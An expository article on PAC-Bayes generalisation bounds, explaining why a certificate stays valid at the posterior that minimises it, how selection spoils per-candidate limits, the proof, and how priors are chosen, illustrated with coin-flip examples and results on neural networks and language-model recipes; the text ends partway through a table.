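# Minimising a PAC-Bayes bound and reporting its value: validity, cost and comparison with held-out tests

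## Risk, bounds and the question of reusing the training data

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on a predictor's error on new data, and it can be computed from the same examples that trained the predictor. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a branch of learning theory that proves guarantees while assuming very little about where the data come from. "Bayes" refers to the Bayesian practice of comparing a distribution chosen before seeing the data with one chosen after. Because the bound is a formula, one can train by searching for the predictor with the lowest bound, then report that lowest value as a guarantee. The value and its confidence level together form a certificate. No labelled examples need to be held out of training for a test set. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) compute PAC-Bayes certificates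 for language models that judge whether other models' responses are safe. Labelled examples can be scarce for this task, and they use the same ones for training and certification.

The procedure invites distrust because training error is too low at the predictor that minimises it. A search for low error favours predictors that happened to do well on those particular examples. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, measured this effect with 25 recipes for answering school maths problems with the language model gpt-4.1-mini. They drew 3,000 random sets of 150 problems, picked the recipe with the fewest errors on each set, and computed a textbook 95% upper limit on its error rate. For recipes fixed in advance, limits of this kind fell below the error rate on the remaining problems in 4.2% to 6.8% of splits on average across four such sweeps,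 close to the intended 5%. For the recipe picked as the best of the 25, the limit was too low in 22.5% of splits.

So choosing a winner by its low error spoiled a limit that was sound for each recipe taken alone. Minimising a PAC-Bayes bound also means choosing a winner by a low number, usually from a far larger set of candidates. Yet the PAC-Bayes limit that Li and Long computed for the same winners covered the held-out error in every one of 12,000 splits. (No failures at all, where the confidence level allowed 5%, also suggests that the limit was a good deal higher than it had to be.)

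### Four candidates and a prior

We can introduce the vocabulary with a smaller sweep by Li and Long, in which gpt-4.1-mini answers each maths problem 1, 3, 5 or 9 times and returns its most frequent answer. Each number of attempts defines one candidate predictor, so there are four.

The risk of a candidate is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution as the data. In classification, or when answers are either right or wrong, as here, the risk is the error rate over all the problems the candidate might be given. Nobody can observe this rate, only the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a given sample. Li and Long used a sample of 659 problems to select the five-vote candidate, which had an empirical risk of 0.039 on that sample.

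Optimism is the amount by which a predictor's empirical risk on the training data understates its risk, because the predictor was chosen to fit those data. With four candidates and 659 problems, optimism is small, and the five-vote candidate also had an error rate of 0.039 on held-out problems. In the sweeps of 150 problems, the winner's optimism averaged between 0.005 and 0.020. Optimism grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of examples, so it can be much larger for a neural network with half a million adjustable weights.

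The prior, *P*, is a reference distribution over the candidates, fixed without the data used to evaluate the bound. Li and Long gave each of the four candidates a weight of 1/4. The posterior, *Q*, is any distribution over the candidates chosen after seeing the data. These terms are slightly misleading, because in Bayesian statistics a fixed rule determines the posterior from the prior and the data. A PAC-Bayes bound requires no such rule and leaves *Q* unrestricted, as Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues point out in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020).

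One choice of *Q* puts all its probability on the five-vote candidate. Another splits the probability evenly between five votes and nine, so the system flips a coin for each new problem to decide how many answers to sample. A system that makes a fresh draw from *Q* for each prediction is called a randomised predictor. With a neural network, the candidates are all possible settings of the weights, *P* and *Q* are usually Gaussian distributions over those settings, and the randomised predictor draws new weights for each input it classifies. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the average risk under *Q*, and do not automatically apply to the single network at the centre of *Q*.

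The last ingredient is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of *Q* from *P*, which measures how far the data have moved the choice away from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right]$$

The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero if *Q* equals *P*. If *P* gives four candidates equal weight, the divergence is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, when *Q* puts all its weight on one of them, and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when *Q* splits its weight evenly between two. The smaller divergence from spreading the weight can help in practice. In a sweep of 27 recipes with another model, Li and Long lowered a certificate from 0.198 to 0.193 by spreading *Q* over three recipes that had tied for first place.

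### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound

Many PAC-Bayes bounds exist. The one that matters most for certificates is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, which John Langford and Matthias Seeger introduced in 2001. Take *n* independent examples from the same distribution, a loss between 0 and 1, and a prior *P* that does not depend on those examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, for all posteriors *Q* at once,

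$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\!\big(2\sqrt{n}/\delta\big)}{n}$$

Here $\hat L(Q)$ is the empirical risk of the randomised predictor on the *n* examples and $L(Q)$ is its risk, the only unknown quantity in the formula. The small kl on the left is the divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability *p* and one with probability *q*:

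$$\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)=p\,\big[\ln p-\ln q\big]+(1-p)\,\big[\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\big]$$

The left-hand side is zero when the two rates agree and grows as they separate. The right-hand side limits how far the true error rate can lie from the observed one. This limit loosens as the posterior moves away from the prior and tightens with more examples. Here δ is the allowed probability that the limit is wrong, so a 95% certificate has δ = 0.05. Raising the confidence loosens the limit slightly, because δ enters only through a logarithm. The factor 2√*n* comes from *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013), which first appeared in 2004. It replaced a 2*n* in the earlier bound, which halves the logarithmic dependence on the sample size.

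To get a limit on the risk one has to turn the inequality around. The kl inverse does this. It is the largest true error rate compatible with an observed error rate *p* and a budget *k*:

$$\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(p,k)=\sup\{q\in[p,1]:\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)\le k\}$$

The kl inverse has no known simple formula, but a computer can find it numerically and quickly. For the five-vote candidate, the budget is (1.39 + 6.93)/659, or about 0.0126 nats per example. With an observed error rate of 0.039, the kl inverse gives 0.078. The certificate would therefore be that, with 95% confidence, this predictor errs on at most 7.8% of new problems. Li and Long report a higher number, 0.109, because their version of the bound adds 13 nats to the numerator so that it holds at every sample size simultaneously. This lets an analyst stop collecting labels at any time.

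The same budget gives very different margins at different error rates. The table compares the kl inverse with a common shortcut, which adds the square root of half the budget to the observed error rate.

| Observed error rate | Limit from the kl inverse | Limit from the square-root shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.079 |
| 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.579 | 0.579 |

The shortcut wastes much of the information in the data when the predictor is accurate, and accurate predictors are the ones people want to certify. It is harmless when the predictor is wrong half the time.

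The most important words in the theorem are "for all posteriors *Q* at once". The textbook limit in the 25-recipe test carried its 95% confidence for each recipe separately, and a search through the recipes could find one where it had failed. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound makes a single statement about every *Q*, and that whole statement is true with probability at least 1 − δ. In 2021 Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, drew the consequence: the bound remains valid even for the *Q* that minimises it. (The proof can cover every *Q* because it controls a single average over the prior, in which *Q* does not appear.)

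The theorem does require that the prior *P* not depend on the certification set, which is the set of examples used to compute the certificate's empirical risk. *P* need not be a good guess, because a poor one raises the limit but leaves it valid. If Li and Long had given the five-vote candidate a prior weight of 0.7 from the start and each of the others 0.1, the limit would have fallen from 0.078 to 0.075. With the same prior, if a different candidate had won with the same number of errors, the limit would have been 0.081.

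### A valid number and a useful one

A certificate's validity is separate from whether it is low enough to be useful. A certificate is valid if the procedure that produced it gives a value below the true risk with probability at most δ. It is tight if it is close to the true risk, and vacuous if it is no better than a bound that could be stated without any data.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, show how far the training error can fall below the risk. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 units to sort 55,000 images of handwritten digits into two classes, after replacing every label with a coin toss. Because the labels were random, every predictor had a risk of one half. The network still reached a training error of 0.007 by memorising the labels, while its error on test images was 0.508. Reporting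 the training error as an upper bound on the risk would therefore have been wrong, even with a generous margin added.

Dziugaite and Roy then built a randomised predictor around the memorising network and optimised a PAC-Bayes bound. The divergence from the prior was 201,131 nats, close to four per training image. With a divergence that large, the kl inverse is about 0.99. They instead report the square-root margin, which is 1.352 and so exceeds any possible error rate. The kl bound of 99% on the predictor's error rate for new images is valid but useless, since guessing errs on 50%.

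With the correct labels, the divergence fell to 5,144 nats. The certificate was 0.161, and the randomised predictor's test error was 0.034. In 2017 it was remarkable to obtain a real guarantee for a network with 471,000 parameters, many more than it had training examples. The certificate still doesn't guarantee an error rate below 10%, although the predictor almost certainly achieves one.

The natural standard of comparison is a test-set bound, an upper limit on risk computed from examples that played no part in choosing the predictor. One sets aside some labelled examples before training, counts the finished predictor's errors on them, and finds the highest true error rate at which so low a count would not be too improbable. Because the predictor does not depend on those examples, the bound needs no correction for optimism and no penalty for the search over predictors. For the digit networks,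 Dziugaite and Roy put the bounds from held-out data at around 3%.

The gap has since narrowed, but it has not closed for networks in general. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) still describes PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from splitting the data. The case for reusing the training data is stronger when labels are few. Foong and colleagues studied samples of 30 to 60 examples, where each example held out for testing is a serious loss to training.

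### From self-bounding to self-certified learning

Algorithms that bound their own error are older than their use with large networks. Freund (1998), in *Self Bounding Learning Algorithms*, called an algorithm self-bounding if it outputs a reliable upper bound on its predictor's error along with the predictor. The usual guarantees of the time were far too pessimistic because they covered every predictor in a class and were set before anyone had seen the data. Freund instead used the data to work out which predictors the algorithm could plausibly have produced from a different sample, and made the bound cover only those. If a decision tree's best split is clearly best at every step, another sample would almost certainly produce the same tree, so the bound needs only a small margin above the training error. The learner could use all the data, which Freund saw as the advantage over holding some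 back.

The proposal to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound goes back to McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*. In Dziugaite and Roy's recipe, one fixes δ and a prior, collects the data, computes the *Q* with the lowest bound, and returns the randomised predictor that *Q* defines. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, derived the form of the best *Q* for a finite set of candidates under a square-root version of the bound. It multiplies each candidate's prior weight by a factor that falls exponentially with the candidate's empirical risk, so candidates that fit well are favoured but the others keep some weight.

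Langford and Caruana first applied PAC-Bayes bounds to neural networks in 2001, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*. They observed that existing bounds for networks often allowed an error rate of 100%. They trained networks with just two hidden units, on 100 synthetic examples and on 200 examples from a standard benchmark, and then added noise to each weight until accuracy dropped by a set amount. Weights that tolerated a lot of noise could stay close to a broad prior, which kept the divergence small. The resulting bounds were not vacuous, and were two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best bound for an ordinary network. Sixteen years later, Dziugaite and Roy used this method but minimised the bound directly by gradient descent, which let them handle networks with hundreds of thousands of weights or more.

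This approach is now called "self-certified learning", a name from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who cite Freund for the idea. By their definition, a self-certified method uses all the available data to output both a predictor and a reasonably tight risk certificate that is valid on unseen data. Validity depends on the theorem and the procedure, but "reasonably tight" is a matter of degree. They write that certificates will not impress anyone until their values match or closely follow the error rates on a test set.

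## Why minimising the bound does not make it false

A coin-flip example makes it easy to calculate how badly a bound can fail when we select the best result, and how much we must add to the bound to keep it valid.

### A thousand coin-flip classifiers

Suppose 1,000 classifiers answer yes-or-no questions by tossing fair coins independently, so each has a risk of exactly 0.5. Someone tests them all on the same 100 labelled examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Each classifier's error count has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the lowest of 1,000 such counts is usually a little over three standard deviations below the mean. The selected classifier therefore makes about 34 errors, which gives it an empirical risk of 0.34.

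For one classifier *h* fixed in advance, we can get a limit from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L(h)\;\le\;\hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For δ = 0.05 and *n* = 100, the margin is the square root of 3.00/200, or 0.12. Adding it to the winner's empirical risk gives a limit of 0.46, which is false because the winner's risk is 0.5.

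The limit is too low for any classifier that makes 37 errors or fewer, which happens in 0.6% of samples for a given classifier. The chance that all 1,000 classifiers make more than 37 errors is 0.994 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.2%. The limit for the classifier with the fewest errors is therefore false in 99.8% of samples, although the same formula gives a correct limit in 99.4% of samples for a classifier fixed in advance.

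Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains the failure in terms of swapping examples. When a classifier is fixed in advance, a new example is interchangeable with one in the sample. But when the sample is used to select the classifier, swapping one of its examples for a new one may change which classifier is selected, so old and new examples are no longer interchangeable.

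The union bound corrects the limit by allowing each classifier a failure probability of 0.05/1,000, so that the chance of any of the 1,000 limits being false is at most 0.05. This adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the 3.0 nats that the confidence level already required. The logarithm in the formula becomes ln(1,000/0.05), or 9.90, and the margin rises to 0.22. The winner's limit is now about 0.56, which is true. It would be false only if some classifier made 27 errors or fewer, which happens in about 0.2% of samples.

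Li and Long simulated the same situation with 256 examples and different numbers of candidates, each with a risk of exactly one half. The table gives averages for the winner, with δ = 0.05.

| Candidates | Winner's empirical risk | Hoeffding limit for one candidate | How often that limit held | PAC-Bayes-kl limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.558 | 98.6% | 0.666 |
| 16 | 0.445 | 0.521 | 88.9% | 0.641 |
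| 128 | 0.419 | 0.495 | 38.8% | 0.626 |

The PAC-Bayes-kl limit held in every trial. It fell as the number of candidates grew, because the selected candidate's empirical risk fell faster than the penalty for selection rose, but the limit stayed well above one half.

### The proof

The union bound divides the 5% failure probability among a list of candidates. The possible weights of a neural network form a continuum, so an equal division would give each setting of the weights zero. The PAC-Bayes proof avoids this division by bounding a single average over all the candidates, using little more than Markov's and Jensen's inequalities.

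It begins with a single predictor *h*, fixed before anyone sees the sample *S*. The quantity *n* kl(*L̂*(*h*)‖*L*(*h*)) measures, in nats, how misleading the sample is about *h*. The exponential of this quantity has a small average over samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(h)\|L(h))}\right]\;\le\;2\sqrt{n}$$

Because the exponential grows so quickly, its average could not be this small unless badly misleading samples were rare. With a loss of 0 or 1 we can compute the average exactly. If *h* has risk μ, the probability of *k* errors contains the factor μ^*k*(1 − μ)^(*n*−*k*), and the exponential contains the same factor in its denominator. The two cancel, which leaves

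$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,\frac{k^{k}\,(n-k)^{n-k}}{n^{n}}$$

The average does not depend on the unknown risk, so it is the same for good and bad predictors. For 100 examples the sum is about 13.2, below 2√100 = 20. Maurer proved that the sum is at most 2√*n* for eight or more examples, and that losses between 0 and 1 cannot produce a larger average than losses of 0 or 1 with the same risk. Li and Long checked the sum directly for one to seven examples.

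Next, average the exponential over the prior:

$$Z(S)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(h)\|L(h))}\right]$$

*Z* is a single random number. It depends on the sample and the prior, and *Q* appears nowhere in it. To find its expected value over samples, swap the order of the two averages: average over samples first, which gives at most 2√*n* for each *h*, and then over the prior. The expected value of *Z* is therefore at most 2√*n* as well. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random number exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

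$$Z(S)\;\le\;\frac{2\sqrt{n}}{\delta}$$

The proof can swap the averages only because the prior does not depend on the sample. Li and Long give an example in which the bound fails because the prior was chosen after seeing the inputs, even without their labels. Suppose the right answer is always 0, and the whole prior is put on a predictor that answers 0 for exactly the inputs in the sample and 1 for all others. If *Q* equals *P*, the empirical risk and the divergence are both zero, so the limit is low. But new inputs never repeat the old ones, so the risk is 1 and the certificate is false every time.

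The step that brings in *Q* is the change-of-measure inequality, which Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, describe as a key step of most PAC-Bayes proofs. For any function φ of the predictor and any distribution *Q*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\phi(h)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{\phi(h)}\right]$$

To derive it, move the divergence to the left and combine everything under one logarithm:

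$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\phi]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ln\frac{P(h)\,e^{\phi(h)}}{Q(h)}\right]\le\ln\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\frac{P(h)\,e^{\phi(h)}}{Q(h)}\right]\le\ln\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[e^{\phi}\right]$$

The first inequality is Jensen's: the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. In the last step, averaging over *Q* cancels the *Q* in the denominator and leaves an average over *P*. (If *Q* gives weight to predictors that *P* rules out, the divergence is infinite and the inequality holds trivially.)

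The inequality is easiest to understand when *Q* puts all its weight on one predictor. It then means that one member's share of a total cannot exceed the total. If 1,000 people own £400 each on average, none of them owns more than £400,000. This step does not involve probability, and the inequality holds for every *Q* on every sample.

Finally, set φ(*h*) equal to *n* kl(*L̂*(*h*)‖*L*(*h*)) and put the pieces together:

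$$n\,\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q)\|L(Q)\big)\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[n\,\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(h)\|L(h)\big)\right]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln Z(S)\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}$$

The leftmost step is Jensen's inequality. The small kl is convex in its two arguments, so the divergence between two averages is at most the average of the divergences. The middle step is the change of measure, and the rightmost is the limit on *Z*. Dividing by *n* gives the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Foong and colleagues prove a more general theorem in the same way, with other convex functions in place of the small kl.

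### Choosing the posterior after the sample

The limit on *Z* is the only one of the three inequalities in that chain that can fail, and whether it fails depends on the prior and the sample alone. Nothing done after the sample is drawn can change whether *Z* is below its limit. If it is, the bound holds for every posterior, including any chosen later.

Let *B*(*Q*, *S*) be the upper limit that the bound gives for the risk *L*(*Q*). On a good sample, *B*(*Q*, *S*) ≥ *L*(*Q*) for every posterior *Q*, including the posterior *Q*\* that minimises *B*. Therefore *B*(*Q*\*, *S*) ≥ *L*(*Q*\*).

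Hoeffding's limit lacks this property because each classifier has its own set of bad samples, on which its limit is false. In the coin example, each set contains 0.6% of all samples, but the 1,000 sets together cover nearly all of them, so a search through the classifiers nearly always finds one whose limit is false. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound has one set of bad samples for all posteriors, with probability at most δ, so searching through the posteriors cannot raise the probability of a false bound above δ.

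The bound also holds regardless of how the posterior is found. Maurer's version of the proof allows any rule that assigns a posterior to each sample, and minimising the bound is one such rule. The value of the bound at the posterior an optimiser returns is valid even if the optimiser stops early, settles in a poor local minimum or minimises something else. Dziugaite and Roy trained their randomised networks on a looser bound with a smooth surrogate loss, then evaluated the kl bound on the result. Lamb and colleagues fine-tune their safety judges in the conventional way and apply the bound afterwards, noting that it requires no assumptions about the learning algorithm. This freedom applies only to the posterior. Using the same data to tune the prior, the training configuration or a free parameter of the bound needs separate justification.

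The coin-flip classifiers show how the charge works. Let the prior give each of them a weight of 1/1,000, and let *Q* put all its weight on the winner. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\ln\frac{1}{1/1000}=\ln 1000\approx 6.9$$

which is exactly what the union bound charged. The budget is (6.9 + 6.0)/100, or 0.129 nats per example, and the kl inverse gives a limit of 0.59. The union bound gave 0.56. The difference comes from the factor 2√*n*, which adds 3.0 nats and which the union bound does not need. With unequal prior weights, the charge for a winner *h* would be ln(1/*P*(*h*)).

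A lucky winner does not invalidate the proof, because it adds little to *Z*. With 34 errors, the sample is misleading about the winner by 5.2 nats, and the exponential of 5.2 is about 183. Multiplying by the prior weight of 1/1,000 gives a contribution of 0.18, and the bound can fail only if *Z* exceeds 400. A single classifier would have to make 25 errors or fewer to push *Z* over 400 by itself. At least one of the 1,000 classifiers does this in about 3 samples out of 10,000.

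Spreading *Q* more widely lowers the divergence but brings in classifiers that make more errors. The table shows what happens in a typical sample as *Q* narrows from all the classifiers to the best one.

| *Q* spreads its weight evenly over | Empirical risk | Divergence in nats | Certificate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 classifiers | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| the best 100 | 0.41 | 2.3 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
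| the best 10 | 0.37 | 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| the best one | 0.34 | 6.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Someone who searches this table for the lowest certificate will report 0.59, which is a valid bound. Searching can reduce the slack in the bound, but on a good sample it cannot produce a certificate below the risk.

Seldin compares older bounds, which penalise the richness of the whole class of predictors, to a buffet where customers pay at the entrance. In this comparison, a PAC-Bayes bound is like a buffet where customers pay at the exit for the dishes they took, and pay nothing if they took none.

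Some penalty is unavoidable because any true bound for the winner must rise from 0.34 to at least 0.5, which alone takes 5.2 of the 6.9 nats. Li and Long prove that, for coin-flip candidates in general, every valid certificate for the winner must include a penalty close to the logarithm of the number of candidates, up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

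A predictor with a minimised certificate can still be poor. In the table, minimisation lowered the certificate from 0.67 to 0.59 entirely by fitting noise, while the risk stayed at 0.5. A fall in the certificate during training therefore does not prove that the risk has fallen, and the posterior with the lowest certificate may not have the lowest risk.

The limit can also be far above the risk. Seldin describes a learner that tries to predict from students' identity numbers whether their birthdays fall on odd or even days. The learner sees *n* students drawn at random from a total of 2*n*. It may choose any rule that assigns odd or even to each number, so it can always reach a training error of zero. It can only guess for the students it has not seen, who make up at least half of the total, so its expected risk is at least 1/4. Hoeffding's formula gives a valid limit, but accounting for all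 2 to the power of 2*n* possible rules adds at least 0.83 to the training error, whatever the sample size, which makes the limit too high to be useful.

The PAC-Bayes proof is itself loose, and Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as its loosest step. With losses of 0 or 1, the average of the exponential is at least √*n*, so calculating that average more precisely could not remove the dependence on sample size. Foong and colleagues note that it has been an open question since 2002 whether the bound holds without its ln(2√*n*) term.

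The confidence level is easier to misread. The 95% in a certificate refers to the procedure's average coverage, which is how often its limits are true across all the samples that might have been drawn. A user who sees a very low certificate may instead want to know how often the limit is true when the procedure gives one this low. This is conditional coverage, which the theorem does not guarantee.

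An upper limit on risk can hold in nearly all samples and still be false whenever it is low. Take a single coin-flip classifier, fixed in advance, and its Hoeffding limit from 100 examples. The limit is true in 99.4% of samples. But the classifier's risk is 0.5, so every limit below 0.5 is false. Those limits come from samples in which the classifier happens to make unusually few errors.

Suppose 1,000 independent teams each have their own coin-flip classifier and their own 100 examples. No team has selected anything, and every team's certificate comes from a valid procedure. A reader who collects the 1,000 certificates and quotes the lowest will quote about 0.46, and will be wrong 99.8% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for one person who tests 1,000 classifiers, because none of the teams' calculations allowed for picking the lowest certificate. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound has the same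 problem. With a single candidate, each team's PAC-Bayes-kl limit falls below 0.5 in only 0.02% of samples, yet the lowest of 1,000 is false about 18% of the time, where the stated confidence allowed 5%. The phrase "for all posteriors" covers the posteriors that one team might choose with one prior and one sample, not other teams' samples.

How much to trust a low certificate depends partly on which other classifiers people are certifying. Suppose 990 of the teams have coin-flip classifiers and the other 10 have classifiers with a risk of 0.2. With Hoeffding's limit, about 16 teams will report a certificate below 0.5, of which 10 have good classifiers and about 6 were lucky. More than a third of these low certificates are therefore false. If all 1,000 classifiers had a risk of 0.2, almost none of the low certificates would be false. No team can tell from its own certificate which situation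 it is in, and the bound cannot reflect the difference because it holds without any assumption about how common good predictors are.

A related obstacle appears in two neighbouring methods. Conformal prediction uses a calibration sample to build sets of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, and scenario optimisation uses sampled constraints to find a decision that should rarely violate new ones. In both, a small number of sample points determine the result, and the user can count them. Calafiore (2026), in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, shows that the count alone supports no useful guarantee conditional on that count that holds for every data distribution, so a low count is not enough to show that a particular result is safe. The user also has to know how the probability of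 seeing that count changes with the sample size. This finding does not concern PAC-Bayes bounds, but it is another case where a guarantee that holds on average no longer holds after conditioning on what the user observed.

Anyone can validly quote the lowest of 1,000 teams' certificates if each team uses δ = 0.05/1,000. The union bound then covers all the teams at once, and the smaller δ adds 6.9 nats to the ln(1/δ) term in each certificate. The number of teams has to include those whose results looked too poor to report. If nobody knows that number, the reader can instead test the predictor with the lowest certificate on fresh examples.

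## Choosing the prior before the certificate is computed

Because the PAC-Bayes theorem restricts only the prior, anyone who wants a certificate has to choose the prior before computing it. This choice also largely determines how low the certificate can go. The randomised version of Dziugaite and Roy's digit network had an empirical risk of 0.028 and a certificate of 0.161. If the prior had happened to match the posterior, the certificate would have been about 0.031, so nearly all of the gap came from the distance between the two distributions.

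With a separate Gaussian for each weight, the divergence is a sum over the weights. Suppose weight *i* has mean *m*ᵢ and variance *s*ᵢ under the posterior, and mean *a*ᵢ and variance *v* under the prior. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\sum_i\left[\frac{(m_i-a_i)^2}{v}+\frac{s_i}{v}-1+\ln\frac{v}{s_i}\right]$$

The first term penalises moving the weight, and the rest penalises a mismatch in width between the prior and the posterior. A wide prior reduces the penalty for movement. But a posterior as wide as that prior adds noise to the weights, which can raise the error, and a narrower posterior increases the penalty for mismatch.

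Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, consider a fixed training algorithm and a bound that adds the empirical risk and the divergence, each multiplied by a constant. When all the data go into the empirical risk, the prior that minimises the expected bound is the posterior averaged over all the samples that might have been drawn. Computing that average requires knowing the data distribution, so in practice people approximate it.

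### A Gaussian around the random starting weights

The simplest valid prior uses no data. Dziugaite and Roy centred their prior on the random initial weights, which are drawn independently of the sample.

Dziugaite and Roy got much better bounds by centring the prior on the network's random initial weights than by centring it on zero. A neural network can compute the same function with many different settings of its weights. For example, reordering the 600 hidden units of the digit network changes none of its predictions. The random initial weights favour one of these orders, and Dziugaite and Roy expected training to leave most of it intact, so that the trained weights would lie closer to the initial weights than to zero. They also considered spreading the posterior over all the equivalent orders, but this can reduce the KL term by at most the logarithm of the number of orders (about 3,240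 nats for 600 units), and they found no practical way to calculate the reduction.

With a data-free prior, the bound can penalise moving away from the prior so heavily that the predictor learns almost nothing. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained small networks on six datasets by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. On HAR, a dataset with six classes of human activity, the random prior had a test error of 0.759. The posterior had a test error of 0.758 and a certificate of 0.789. An ordinary network reached an error of 0.015 on HAR.

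### A variance from a grid fixed in advance

The prior also needs a variance, and a bad guess can greatly increase the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. If the posterior gives every weight the same variance and the prior's variance is twice as large, the mismatch adds 0.097 nats per weight, or about 45,000 nats for a network with 471,000 weights. Tuning the variance freely on the data would violate the theorem's condition that the prior not depend on that data.

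Dziugaite and Roy took a way out from Langford and Caruana. They fixed an infinite list of variances in advance and used a union bound to pay for choosing among them:

$$v_j=0.1\,e^{-j/100},\qquad j=1,2,3,\dots$$

Neighbouring values differ by 1%. The bound for the *j*th variance gets a failure probability of 6δ/(π²*j*²), and these probabilities add up to δ over the whole list. Using the *j*th variance therefore adds

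$$2\ln j+\ln\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

nats to the numerator of the bound. Dziugaite and Roy began their search at a variance of e⁻⁶, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05. There *j* is about 370 and the cost is 12.3 nats, a quarter of one per cent of the 5,144 nats they paid for the divergence. They let the variance change continuously during training and afterwards rounded it to whichever neighbour on the list gave the better bound. With equal posterior variances, this rounding costs at most 3 nats.

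*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) notes that a single prior mixing all the listed ones can give such a bound. If the *j*th Gaussian has weight *p*ⱼ in the mixture, the divergence from the mixture exceeds the divergence from that Gaussian by at most ln(1/*p*ⱼ). With *p*ⱼ = 6/(π²*j*²), ln(1/*p*ⱼ) is again 12.3 nats. The mixture makes it easier to see why the method is valid, because the analyst fixes the whole mixture before looking at any data.

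### A prior trained on part of the data

A grid can fix the width of the prior, but the prior's centre is still a set of random weights. In 2007, Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed getting a better centre by training the prior on some of the data and computing the bound on the rest.

Take CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and split it in half. The first 25,000 images train an ordinary network, and its weights become the centre of the prior. Training then continues from there to find the posterior, and this stage may use all 50,000 images. The second 25,000 are the certification set. If *C* is this set and *n*_C its size, the certificate, which *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) writes out in this form, is

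$$L(Q)\;\le\;\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\hat L_C(Q),\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt{n_C}/\delta)}{n_C}\right)$$

The first half of the data must be excluded from both the empirical risk and the count *n*_C, because the prior depends on it. The second half can be used both to train the posterior and to compute the certificate.

Using some of the data to choose the prior lowers the divergence but leaves fewer examples to divide it by. This tightens the bound roughly when the divergence falls by a larger proportion than the number of certification examples does. If 90% of the data is used for the prior, the divergence has to fall by more than 90%, plus a little further to offset the logarithmic term.

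Dziugaite and colleagues constructed a case where a data-dependent prior turns a vacuous bound into a useful one. A linear classifier learns from 100 examples, one at a time, and the *t*th example changes the weights by an amount proportional to 1/*t*. Most of the input is noise, which accumulates in the weights. Even the best data-free prior gives a vacuous bound on average, because it cannot depend on the noise in the early examples. When the prior may depend on the first 24 examples, the bound falls to about 0.15. Those examples contribute 98% of the variance of the accumulated noise, so a prior that depends on them removes nearly all the uncertainty about the final weights and leaves 76 examples for computing the bound.

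Dziugaite and colleagues found something similar in real networks trained on image datasets by gradient descent. Most of the variability in the final weights came from early in training, and a run on the first part of the data predicted the final weights fairly well.

### How much data to give the prior

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues varied the share of the data used to choose the prior in their study of six datasets. The table gives the certificates for four of these datasets, with the number of training examples in brackets.

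| Share of data for the prior | Spambase (3,680) | Bioresponse (3,000) | HAR (8,238) | Mammography (8,946) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.485 | 0.531 | 0.789 | 0.038 |
| 10% | 0.213 | 0.344 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| 25% | 0.197 | 0.314 | 0.042 | 0.024 |
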